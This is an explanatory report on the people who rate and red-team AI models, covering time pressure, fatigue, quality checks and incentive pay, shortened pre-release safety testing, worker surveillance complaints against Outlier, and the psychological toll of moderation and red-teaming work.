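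Everyone in that experiment worked under a time limit, so it can't show how many more mistakes people would have caught with an extra half hour. Wen and colleagues also used small models from 2023, which made far more mistakes than current ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's systems. Time limits still matter, because if they keep raters from noticing a persuasive mistake, RLHF can reinforce it. The errors that remain in better models may also take longer to find, in which case raters will catch a smaller share of them under a time limit that was adequate for an older model.

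### A day's workload

A time limit that is reasonable for one task can still be exhausting over a full day of tasks. The Christian Science Monitor's *These English PhDs helped train Google's AI bot* quotes written testimony from a GlobalLogic prompt engineer, also signed by seven colleagues, that describes workers completing close to "a thousand tasks a day". Mariangela Mihai, an anthropologist who worked on Gemini, said she and a team of four got through 12,000 queries in four days. If four people split these equally over eight-hour days, each would have handled 750 a day, or one every 38 seconds. GlobalLogic's executives didn't respond to the newspaper's request for an interview.

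These numbers come from workers who were campaigning for better pay, and no published logs confirm them. They must also refer to a different kind of task from the ones with 15-minute timers. A "task" may be a glance at one reply or a long piece of research, so the number of tasks in a dataset is a poor guide to how much work went into it.

Job cuts can increase the workload of those who stay. GlobalLogic had about 1,800 raters in January 2025 and about 1,400 by May, according to Fraizer, and one team learned that its workload would rise. If total work had stayed the same, each remaining rater would have had about 29% more to do. GlobalLogic also stopped content moderators from asking one another too many questions, while still expecting 97% accuracy. A moderator who can't ask a colleague about an unclear case has to spend time working it out or guess.

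Some workers are tired before they start. Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she and others would leave their computers on and start work at 3 a.m. when well-paid jobs appeared. Many raters also have another job, so even when a vendor caps its shifts, they may be working those shifts at the end of a longer day.

### How fatigue shows in the data

Fatigue is a decline in attention and care that worsens with continued work and eases with rest. Tired raters may still answer every item on time, so a developer often has to infer fatigue from the ratings.

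The most direct sign of fatigue is a fall in accuracy during a session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of healthy patients' scans that a radiologist correctly clears, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The radiologists would therefore have wrongly flagged about 17 of every 100 healthy patients early on and 28 later. Fatigue may thus add false alarms as well as missed problems. A tired rater could mark more harmless answers as harmful, and a model trained on those labels would refuse too much.

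Mou and colleagues also looked for declines in accuracy in CIFAR-10H, a set of more than 500,000 labels from crowd workers who sorted small pictures into categories such as frogs and trucks. They found that nine of the 2,571 workers became less accurate by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session, all of whom had passed the dataset's attention checks. One or two of the nine might have shown such a drop by chance. The result is better evidence that attention checks can miss a decline than that large declines are common.

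Short sessions may cause little fatigue. Lim and colleagues saw no substantial decline during their dog task, which took under 45 minutes including training, though they examined only five people from each group. Workers who check facts all day face very different conditions.

Developers often don't know the right answers and so can't measure accuracy. They can still measure how often raters agree. Simple percentages can mislead here, because two people who choose labels at random will sometimes match. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, explains the usual correction, a statistic called kappa:

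kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) tracks kappa over a project that lasted about ten weeks. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, a language of southern Africa, labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to judge. After a training round, they worked through seven batches of 500. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With a chance agreement of one in five, this means two students chose the same label for about 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the last.

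The students also began to repeat the same label in a row more often, which Abdulmumin and colleagues treat as a sign of working on autopilot. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the last two batches. The rise was clearest for two of the three students.

These runs are weak evidence, however. Negative and neutral tweets each made up over 40% of the final dataset, so even a perfect annotator would often give the same label twice in a row. If the tweets came in random order, the average run would be about 1.6 labels long, and the later runs are only a little longer. Long runs can help a developer decide whose work to inspect, but they don't justify dismissing anyone.

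Labelling speed was a poor warning sign of falling agreement. The students' median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under nine by the sixth batch. But they sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was still high, and agreement dropped most sharply between the fourth and fifth, after their speed had levelled off.

Agreement depended much more on whether the three students labelled a tweet at about the same time. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets they all labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues link the widening time gaps to university deadlines, which led the students to spread later batches over more days.

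Part of the decline in agreement may have come from the students starting to judge independently, rather than from fatigue. All three reached the same tweet within a minute 901 times, so they were probably working side by side. The software hid their labels from one another, but it couldn't stop them from talking. If they did talk, agreement in the early batches was artificially high. The study is good evidence that an overall kappa (0.76 here) can conceal a large change during a project, but it can't separate fatigue from changes in how the students worked together.

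Agreement can also stay high while quality falls. If tired raters all start choosing "neutral", or always prefer the longer answer, they will agree more often. To detect this, a developer would need to spread items with known answers through the whole session.

Giving each rater the items in a different random order takes almost no effort and limits the harm from fatigue. If long conversations always come last, raters will be tired when they judge them, and errors will concentrate in that part of the dataset. Random ordering spreads the effects of fatigue about equally across all kinds of items. If the developer also records the time and position of every label, they can compare early judgements with late ones.

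### Days or months before a release

Testers as a group also work to a deadline, usually the model's release. On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time it gave people to test its models for safety. According to The Decoder's summary of the story, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with the newer o3. Windows Central reported that the cuts affected OpenAI's own safety staff as well as outside groups. People involved described less thorough testing with fewer resources, and some said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with its competitors. OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

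*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, which makes it much stronger than a single complaint. But the comparison between six months of testing for GPT-4 and "days" for o3 may be uneven. Six months could be the total time anyone spent testing GPT-4, while "days" could be what particular testers got with a nearly finished o3. OpenAI may have tested earlier versions of o3 for longer.

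Later documents don't show whether testers now get more time. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside organisations testing early checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before its release. The only duration it gives is for a "multi-week" review of the company's methods for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. The outside reviewers assessed OpenAI's tests but didn't repeat them.

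METR, an organisation that evaluates how well AI models can act on their own, lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023 in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The list gives a date for each report but not how long the testing took. For its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the final checkpoint, to a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards) and to the model's raw reasoning. Testing the final checkpoint matters because further training can introduce flaws absent from earlier ones. But testers benefit from such access only if they have time to use it.

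METR has also tried assessing risks on a schedule that doesn't depend on a product launch. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, with an assessment window from 16 February to 16 March. METR ran a second exercise from August to October. A fixed schedule removes the pressure to finish before a launch and covers models the public never sees. But a company may release a new model between two assessments.

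### What a short window misses

A short testing window makes rare flaws much harder to find. Suppose ten testers each do six productive hours of testing a day. They complete 180 hours in three days and 1,800 hours in 30 working days. If a flaw turns up at random, on average once every T hours, the chance of seeing it at least once in t hours is

1 − e^(−t/T).

| How often the flaw turns up | Chance of finding it in 3 days | Chance of finding it in 30 days |
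|---|---|---|
| Once every 100 hours | 83% | almost 100% |
| Once every 1,000 hours | 16% | 83% |
| Once every 10,000 hours | 2% | 16% |

Testers find most of the common flaws whether they have three days or 30, so a report from the shorter test can look nearly as thorough. Rare flaws that the shorter test misses can still appear after release. If a million people each use the model for an hour and encounter the rarest flaw at the same rate as the testers, it will appear about 100 times.

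A company could fit 1,800 hours into three days by hiring 100 testers, and automated attackers can add many more attempts at little cost. This helps with flaws that anyone might find by chance, but some testing has to happen in sequence. Testers have to learn how a new model behaves before they can guess where it is weak. They may then have to build software for an attack, or find a specialist who can tell whether the model's instructions for a laboratory procedure would work. One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities became apparent only two months into testing. A larger team might have found them sooner, but probably not within a few days.

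Testers also need time to check fixes. If they find a jailbreak on the last day, the developer can block that exact prompt, but nobody will know before release whether a reworded version still works. The problem is worse when red teaming starts late in development.

Readers can apply the formula to a real test only if the developer publishes how many hours people spent on it. Anthropic reported roughly 74 hours for Trajectory Labs' test of Fable 5.1. The testers averaged about 88 requests an hour, or one every 41 seconds, so they probably automated much of the work. The total therefore gives little idea of how long a person spent thinking about any one attack.

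## Checking the work and rewarding measured quality

Hours and task counts show how much work a buyer paid for, but not how carefully people did it. Care is hard to check because most preference labels have no answer key, and nobody has a complete list of a new model's flaws to compare with a red teamer's findings. Even two careful raters can prefer different responses. Buyers can choose from five indirect checks.

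| Check | What it detects | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Gold questions: tasks with known answers, hidden among ordinary ones | Guessing and inattention on clear cases | Getting clear cases right, or recognising which tasks are tests |
| Repeated items: one rater sees the same task twice | Random answers | Answering the same way each time, even by a crude rule |
| Agreement with other raters | Unusual answers | Predicting what most raters will choose |
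| Expert review of a sample | Mistakes that the expert recognises | Matching the expert's taste as well as the facts |
| Tracking of speed and activity | Idle time, shared accounts, pasted answers | Looking busy at the expected pace |

Red teaming has a rough equivalent of the gold question. A developer can plant a known weakness in a test model and see which testers find it.

### What a bonus for passing does to effort

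A buyer who pays a bonus for good results on these checks sees the labels but not the effort behind them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) and *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyse this as what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party pays another whose actions it can't observe.

In both models, the buyer first announces a contract: base pay, plus a bonus if the rater does well enough on n checked items. The rater then decides how carefully to work, or turns the job down if something else is more attractive. Greater care takes more effort, and the rater chooses the level that maximises

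value of the expected pay − cost of the effort.

The buyer wants to maximise the value of the labels minus the pay, knowing that the rater will respond in this way. The models also assume that raters dislike risk, so a bonus that depends partly on luck is worth less to them than a guaranteed payment equal to the average bonus, and the buyer has to make up the difference.

Suppose a rater gets a $10 bonus for answering at least 90% of the gold questions correctly. The rater's accuracy determines the chance of earning the bonus.

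| Rater's accuracy | Chance of passing with 20 gold questions | Chance of passing with 100 gold questions |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4% | almost 0% |
| 80% | 21% | 1% |
| 90% | 68% | 58% |
| 95% | 92% | 99% |

On a 20-question test, improving from 80% to 90% accuracy is worth about $4.70 to the rater, while improving from 70% to 80% is worth $1.70. A rater at 95% would gain 75 cents by becoming perfect. With 100 questions, that gain falls to 11 cents. The longer test is better at denying the bonus to poor raters, but it gives good ones almost no financial reason to improve.

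The two papers prove a general version of this. As the buyer checks more items, a rater who wants the bonus can work closer to the threshold and still be fairly sure of passing. If raters' effort were fixed, the chance of misjudging them would shrink exponentially with the number of checks, n. Because raters adjust their effort, the buyer's loss from being unable to observe it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n).

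Liu, Wang and colleagues show that paying in proportion to the score does better than a pass-or-fail bonus. The loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checked items, and no other contract can improve on that rate. By these formulas, going from 100 checked items to 400 would remove about 56% of the remaining loss with a pass-or-fail bonus and 75% with proportional pay. According to Liu, Cai and colleagues, however, a threshold gives the buyer clearer control over the minimum quality.

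These results assume an idealised rater who knows the rules and can judge the odds. A rater who doesn't know the threshold can't aim just above it, but also can't tell how much they would gain by taking extra care.

### Choosing gold questions

Liu, Cai and colleagues set two conditions for a good gold question. Its answer must be certain, because when people split evenly on a question, a "wrong" answer isn't evidence of carelessness. It must also look like the other tasks, or raters can save their effort for gold questions. The researchers recommend between a few tens and a hundred gold questions, since raters can game a small set more easily.

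To find candidate gold questions with little effort, they take the comparisons on which an existing reward model is most confident. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time in the tenth of comparisons where its confidence was highest. They suggest that human experts could then screen the candidates. Screening matters because a reward model can be confident and wrong. If it strongly prefers the fluent but false answer about ibuprofen, the rater who looked up the interaction would be marked wrong on a gold question built from that choice.

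They then tested gold questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person chose the safer of two responses in nine tasks, two of which were gold questions, and could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by getting both right. Half the participants saw gold questions that looked like ordinary tasks, and the other half saw the same questions with an instruction to select a particular response.

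| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven tasks, if passed | Accuracy on the other seven tasks, if failed |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary task | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Raters who passed the ordinary-looking questions scored 11 percentage points higher than those who failed them, compared with a gap of seven points for the instructed questions. But 11 points on seven tasks is less than one extra correct answer per person, and each half had only 45 people, including both those who passed and those who failed.

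The experiment also can't show that gold questions make anyone try harder, though Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that the questions influence behaviour. There was no comparison group without gold questions, and people who were already careful would have passed them more often.

Gold questions also reveal little about how well raters judge subtle cases, because their answers have to be certain. A rater could pass all of them and still see nothing wrong with a chatbot that gives calorie estimates to someone with an eating disorder.

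### Expert review and repeated items

Experts can judge subtle cases, but using them to measure a rater's care takes a lot of checking. When preferences differ, an expert's label is only one more opinion. Liu, Wang and colleagues assume that a rater judges a share η of the items carefully and picks at random on the rest. The rater then agrees with the expert with probability

(1 + cη) / 2,

where c is close to 1 if the rater and the expert share clear preferences, and close to 0 if most comparisons are close calls. The same formula works for repeated items if 1 − δ replaces c. Here δ/2 is the chance that a rater gives different answers to the same item despite judging it carefully.

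The next table uses this model to compare a fully careful rater with one who guesses on a fifth of the items. The last column gives roughly how many checks a buyer needs to tell the two apart, with a 5% risk of mistaking either one for the other. It assumes that careful raters contradict themselves on 5% of repeated items, and that experts' preferences are as divided as everyone else's.

| Check | Agreement, fully careful rater | Agreement, rater who guesses on a fifth | Checks needed |
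|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, when 90% of people prefer the same answer | 82% | 76% | 440 |
| Expert, when 70% prefer the same answer | 58% | 56% | 10,300 |
| Repeated items | 95% | 86% | 110 |

For three real preference datasets, Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated that a buyer would need to inspect 100 to 500 labels per rater, even under optimistic assumptions. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week and the buyer assesses the rater weekly, an expert would have to redo a few hundred labels each week, so the buyer might as well pay the expert to do the labelling. A fourth dataset, in which most preferences were clear, needed far fewer checks.

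Repeated items look efficient here partly because careless raters in the model choose at random. But someone who always picks the longer answer will be perfectly consistent without reading either. An expert is much more useful when the question has a factual answer. For example, a pharmacist can tell when a rater's consistent judgments about ibuprofen are wrong.

### What inconsistent ratings mean

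Raters often contradict themselves, and carelessness may not be the only reason. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared the scores that the same person gave two very similar items on a 100-point scale. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs in PRISM, a dataset of chatbot reply ratings, and 36% of pairs in PluriHarms, a dataset that rates how harmful prompts are. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

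Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many ratings don't record a preference the rater already held. People may have no real opinion about a greeting, or may form one from whatever the wording brings to mind. If so, docking a rater's pay for inconsistency can penalise them for a badly chosen question.

Removing inconsistent raters can also change which prompts are labelled harmful. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out highly inconsistent raters, the majority's classification of harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency makes harm ratings too lenient overall, but part of the pattern may come from the scale itself, because someone who rates almost everything 100 has little room to contradict themselves. A bonus for consistency could therefore favour strict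 raters over careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

Consistency checks also miss differences in how raters understand the question. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, both can be consistent while measuring different things.

### How agreement scoring can hide a true finding

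Comparing raters would reveal such a difference, but it can also penalise the one rater who is right. Suppose five raters judge the same 100 conversations about food. Eighty-five are harmless, five are plainly harmful, and ten are subtly harmful because the model gives calorie estimates to someone who is restricting their food. Four raters notice only the five plainly harmful ones. The fifth, who used to work in an eating-disorder clinic, correctly marks all 15 harmful conversations.

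The majority judges five conversations harmful, so the ten subtle findings are lost. The platform then scores each rater against the majority and suspends anyone who scores below 92%. It replaces the former clinic worker with someone who marks every conversation harmless without reading it.

| Rater | Correct judgements | Agreement with the majority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former clinic worker | 100% | 90% | Suspended |
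| Each of the other four | 90% | 100% | Keeps working |
| Careless replacement | 85% | 95% | Keeps working |

On the same conversations, the group's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) would rise from 0.69 to 0.74 after the replacement. The platform would record an improvement even though it had swapped its best rater for its worst. James warns against reading agreement scores this way, since they show whether raters apply a scheme consistently but not whether they are measuring the right thing.

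The finding could also be lost without a suspension. If the former clinic worker sees her score fall whenever she marks a subtle case, she can raise it again by marking only what she expects the other raters to notice. The subtle cases she skips are then missing even from the individual labels.

### When careless work is the bigger problem

Still, a rater who disagrees with everyone else is often wrong. Some raters also cheat, and honest workers resent it. Liu, Cai and colleagues quote someone who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on Outlier, Scale AI's platform, and complained that "People tried to cheat and scam the system".

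In a larger invented example, five raters judge 1,000 conversations, ten of which contain a subtle harm. Each rater has a 20% chance of noticing each harm and a 2% chance of flagging a harmless conversation. About 102 conversations will get at least one flag, but about 95 of those will be harmless, so treating every flag as correct would add many errors to the dataset.

A majority vote removes nearly all of the false alarms, but on average it finds fewer than one of the ten harms. If an expert instead reads every conversation that anyone flagged, they will find about seven of the ten, provided they recognise the harm. That takes about a tenth of the work of reviewing everything. But if careless raters push the false-alarm rate to 10%, the expert will have to read more than 400 conversations.

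Careless work is therefore a bigger concern than suppression when most people can see the right answer, or when raters make so many mistakes that reviewing their disagreements is impractical. The reverse is true when harms are rare and only a few raters know enough to recognise them.

A buyer can address both concerns by using gold questions to remove careless raters and having an expert review any lone flag before counting it against anyone. The expert's background should differ from the majority's because, as James notes, similar experts can agree closely while sharing the same biases. For subjective tasks, James also recommends preserving disagreement and reporting how widely the labels varied. This lets later readers look for findings that a majority vote discarded.

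### Scores that workers can't see into

Raters often don't know which of these checks produced their score. Suspensions and unclear standards were common in the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity. A worker who loses access to tasks without an explanation can't tell whether they made mistakes, disagreed with a careless majority or set off an automated fraud check.

Activity tracking is another possible cause. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale AI's notice of 19 August 2026 describes a tool that, on some Outlier projects, captures the worker's screen about once a minute and sometimes records video. Automated detections can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single capture. Workers who refuse the monitoring can't start or continue paid sessions on those projects.

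Such a tool can catch someone copying a task into a chatbot, but it is less able to tell a rater who is thinking from one who has left the desk. It may also discourage red teamers from looking up alarming material they need in order to judge whether a model's answer is dangerous, though no study has measured this.

### The privacy complaints against Outlier

On 27 October 2026, the European privacy group noyb announced in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* that it had filed five complaints against Scale AI under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. noyb puts the number of Outlier's freelancers at more than 900,000, but the complaints don't establish how many of them the company tracked.

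The complaints allege three main kinds of violation:

- **Tracking.** Up to 19 trackers follow people as they work and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that the records could be turned into a video replay of a work session. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, adds that the alleged trackers include advertising pixels from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook.
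- **Identity checks.** Workers have to send identity documents and video of their faces to a verification company called Persona, which repeats the checks without explanation.
- **Unanswered requests.** Four workers asked for their personal data and got no reply.

Scale AI called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" on 28 October, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). The company said it discloses its practices and that they require workers' consent. It said it uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people accurately. It added that workers switch on the screen-recording tool themselves, and that it does not sell their personal data or use it to train customers' models.

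The company's screen-monitoring notice complicates the point about consent because, as Popular AI reports, it gives "legitimate interests" as the legal basis for monitoring and explicitly does not rely on consent under the regulation. The notice covers only the screen tool, so it doesn't settle whether the web trackers or identity checks are lawful. No regulator had established any wrongdoing when Popular AI published its account on 3 November.

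noyb wants regulators to fine Scale AI, and also to examine how Outlier assigns tasks, as Bot Mutiny notes. An investigation of task assignment could reveal whether quality scores or recorded activity determine who gets work, which Outlier's raters would need to know to judge whether an unpopular finding could cost them their income.

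## Harm from disturbing content and ways to reduce it

Some red teamers and raters spend much of their time working with content that involves violence, sexual abuse and hate speech. Researchers have measured the health effects most carefully in content moderators.

### Distress among content moderators

In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry. They measured psychological distress over the past week on a scale from 0 to 40 and secondary trauma on a scale from 17 to 85. Secondary trauma means symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) that come from exposure to other people's suffering or to violent material.

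About a third of the moderators scored 13 or more for distress, a level that suggests depression. The 46 people who said they saw distressing content every day had the highest average scores. The table shows how much higher their scores were than those of other moderators, after adjusting for age, sex, location and time in the job, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Daily exposure compared with | Extra distress (scale 0–40) | Extra secondary trauma (scale 17–85) |
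|---|---|---|
| Weekly or monthly exposure | 4.5 (0.6 to 8.4) | 8.7 (2.5 to 14.9) |
| Less frequent exposure | 4.7 (1.1 to 8.3) | 8.9 (3.2 to 14.6) |

Spence and DeMarco call this a dose-response effect, in which more exposure goes with more harm. But moderators with weekly or monthly exposure scored almost the same as those with less, so the results look more like a jump at daily exposure than a steady rise. The intervals are also wide, and the true gap in distress could be less than one point or more than eight.

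Because 80% of the company's moderators replied, the results probably don't come mainly from unhappy people choosing to answer. The larger problem is that the survey took place only once and asked how often people saw content they found distressing. Someone who is already depressed may find more posts distressing, so distress could raise reported exposure, and exposure could also raise distress. Respondents had been moderators for only 21 months on average, so the people the job harmed most may have already left, which would make the job look safer than it is.

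Moderators' wellbeing also depends on things other than the content. Half of the 89 respondents who had moved from customer support to moderation said their wellbeing had improved. Spence and DeMarco suggest that this might be due to the wellbeing service the company had designed around moderators' work.

For a few people the harm is severe. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a 35-year-old woman in Barcelona with no psychiatric history who developed PTSD after five years as a moderator. She had daily panic attacks, nightmares and an intense fear for her son's safety. Therapy and an antidepressant helped only partly. One case can't show how common this is, but it is a reason not to rely on treating people after they become ill.

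### A resilience programme with no control group

Employers often offer training meant to prevent such harm. In *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) followed 311 moderators in the resilience programme at TaskUs, an outsourcing company. In paid sessions during their shifts, the moderators practised ways to calm themselves and cope with stress. The researchers also worked for TaskUs, but in a separate team from the people who ran the programme.

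Among the 131 moderators who answered all three surveys, average secondary trauma rose from 20.2 to 20.4 to 21.2 on a 10–50 scale, an increase small enough to be due to chance. Burnout rose by 1.2 points on the same scale, and resilience fell by 0.9 points on a 0–40 scale. Savio and colleagues think the programme probably helped keep secondary trauma stable.

The study can't support that conclusion, because it had no control group of moderators who did the same work without the programme. Secondary trauma might have stayed flat anyway, especially as TaskUs screens applicants for traits that should help them cope.

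The study may also have missed the people who were doing worst. It included only those who had stayed at least five months, and 180 of the 311 have no third survey. Calculated from the published averages, burnout at the second survey averaged 19.4 among those 180, compared with 17.7 among people who answered the third, and secondary trauma averaged 22.3 compared with 20.4. Some of the 180 had not worked there long enough for another survey, but others may have quit. The surveys ran for 18 months but covered only about 11 months of each person's employment.

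Savio and colleagues argue that denying moderators the programme to create a comparison group would be unethical. They suggest giving groups different versions or amounts of it instead. A company that can't launch a programme everywhere at once could also choose at random which offices start first.

### What differs for red teamers

Red teamers, unlike moderators, help produce the disturbing material, often by writing as a harasser, a trafficker or a racist. Pendse and colleagues argue that this "interactional labor" adds its own risks, because testers may feel partly responsible for the output. One is moral injury, the guilt or shame that can follow from doing or witnessing something that violates one's own values.

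Pendse and colleagues take most of their evidence from red teamers from Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), who surveyed 67 content workers and interviewed 22 in the summer of 2023 for *AURA*. Only nine of the 67 and seven of the 22 did any red teaming. Pendse and colleagues also quote a 2024 Boston Globe essay in which Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong wrote that their own red teaming took "a deep emotional toll". The rest of Pendse and colleagues' evidence comes from other occupations.

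| Possible harm | Evidence from red teamers | Evidence from other people |
|---|---|---|
| Moral injury | Interviews by Zhang and colleagues; the Boston Globe essay | Soldiers who killed; slaughterhouse workers |
| Intrusive thoughts and poor sleep | A survey by Zhang and colleagues that combines nine red teamers with 58 other workers | Content moderators |
| Difficulty leaving the role | None | Actors who began to share their characters' thoughts or symptoms |
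| Compassion fatigue, a loss of sympathy for others | The essay's description of work that never ends | Therapists and social workers |
| Trauma from documenting harm | None | Conflict photographers |

The evidence for moral injury is the most specific to red teaming. One person told Zhang and colleagues that they read white supremacist blogs, absorbed how people there talk, and brought that language back to the team. The researchers concluded that the better people were at red teaming, the worse they could feel about themselves for what they had made the model produce. Success makes most jobs easier to bear, so an employer who praises a tester for a horrifying result may misjudge how the tester feels about it.

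Pendse and colleagues overstate the evidence when they say that red teamers report nightmares, poor sleep and hypervigilance. Zhang and colleagues pooled all respondents' answers on sleep and nightmares, and five of the nine red teamers also moderated content or labelled data. The pooled answers weren't especially alarming. Sleep averaged between "fair" and "good", and nightmares or intrusive thoughts were rare. Because of the pooling, the survey also has no separate results for raters' health, although 36 of the 67 respondents labelled data.

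Knowing that a chatbot is a machine may not remove the stress of working with it. Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a virtual woman when she answered questions wrongly. The participants showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The stress was weaker, but present, when they communicated with her only by text, as most red teamers do with a chatbot. However, the experiment measured a brief reaction, so it can't show that months of such work cause lasting harm.

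Some evidence suggests less harm. The crowd workers in Anthropic's early red-teaming project felt positive about their tasks, according to Pendse and colleagues. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, red teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week with harmful content, which was less than the other workers did. Of the whole sample, 61% spent 30 to 40 hours. A full-time red teamer at a vendor could have a very different experience.

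### Red teamers before and after a session

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured red teamers directly in a newer study, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. They recruited 20 South Koreans who had attended universities outside Seoul. Graduates of these universities are stereotyped as less able. The participants spent 45 minutes trying to get chatbots to express that stereotype. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful.

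Distress and negative mood both rose, on average by about one standard deviation of the individual changes. If those changes followed a bell curve, roughly five in six participants felt worse afterwards. Participants also expected more prejudice from others and thought less well of their group's standing, though their personal self-esteem didn't change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted strongly enough for the researchers to recommend further support. One described a pounding heart, and two said they felt drained or ashamed.

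Yet 14 of the 20 said that 45 minutes was too short and were disappointed to stop. Many saw themselves as protecting others from biased AI. People can evidently find the work both worthwhile and upsetting, so a tester's enthusiasm doesn't reliably show whether they need a break.

The study had no control group, such as people who tried to make the chatbots fail at arithmetic, so it can't separate the effect of insulting content from that of hard, frustrating work. Participants who found the task more frustrating had larger rises in negative mood. They filled in the second set of questionnaires straight after the session, so the study didn't measure how long the distress lasted. The attacks also involved a stereotype about the participants themselves, which may be more upsetting than playing a stranger.

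### Lawsuits over psychological harm

Courts have already heard claims of this kind from social media moderators. Gillespie and colleagues note that the diagnostic criteria for PTSD include repeated exposure to traumatic content at work, and that moderators have cited this in lawsuits against their employers. Spence and DeMarco write that a Spanish court ruled that a Facebook moderator's mental illness came from the job, and that Meta settled a case accusing it of failing to protect moderators from psychological injury.

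A settlement ends a claim without deciding who was right, so only the Spanish case produced a finding about the cause of an illness. Neither case concerned someone who rated or attacked an AI model. A freelance red teamer who works for several vendors might find such a claim harder to win, because they would have to show which company's work caused the illness and which was responsible for preventing it.

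### Consent, screening and opt-outs

Informed consent requires more than a warning that content may be sensitive. Several people told Zhang and colleagues that they had misjudged the job before starting, and many wanted clearer warnings about what they would see and how it might affect them. Kim and colleagues gave such a warning in their advert and repeated it before the session. They also promised full pay to anyone who stopped early, and one participant stopped ten minutes before the end. By contrast, a red teamer who is paid only for successful attacks gives up possible earnings by stopping early.

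No study here shows that consent reduces harm. Distress rose in the Korean study despite the warnings, a right to stop and a trained observer. Consent is still necessary, because people can't judge whether to accept a risk that nobody has described to them.

Screening can keep out people at particular risk, but it may also remove some of the best testers. Kim and colleagues excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. Among the 20 people who took part, those who were more sensitive to bias had more successful attacks, with a correlation of 0.49, although the sample is too small for a precise estimate. Many based their attacks on their own experience. One, who worked as a private tutor, had the chatbot play a parent who interviews a tutor from a regional university and then insults the tutor to a friend.

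Opt-outs let workers refuse a topic without leaving the job, but they can also leave one category of harm with little testing. Suppose ten testers have 40 hours each and divide their time equally among five kinds of harm, including child exploitation. Eight of them then decline that topic and spend the time on the other four. The table shows the chance of finding a flaw that turns up at random, on average once in every 50 hours of testing.

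| What happens | Hours spent on child exploitation | Chance of finding the flaw | Hours for each willing tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opts out | 80 | 80% | 8 |
| Eight opt out and nobody fills the gap | 16 | 27% | 8 |
| Eight opt out and the other two fill the gap | 80 | 80% | 40 |
| Eight opt out and eight willing testers join | 80 | 80% | 8 |

If nobody fills the gap, the company could truthfully report that ten people spent 400 hours testing for five kinds of harm and found no failures involving child exploitation. Readers would have no reason to suspect that this topic got only 4% of the time. Giving the missing hours to the two remaining testers would restore the coverage but expose them to five times as much of the material. Bringing in more willing testers would restore it without adding to those two testers' exposure, but it costs more.

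The company has to record hours and attempts for each kind of harm to notice gaps in testing left by opt-outs. It can do this without recording who opted out or why, which matters because people may not opt out if they have to explain themselves to a manager. If the company can't fill a gap before release, its report should give the hours for that kind of harm separately.

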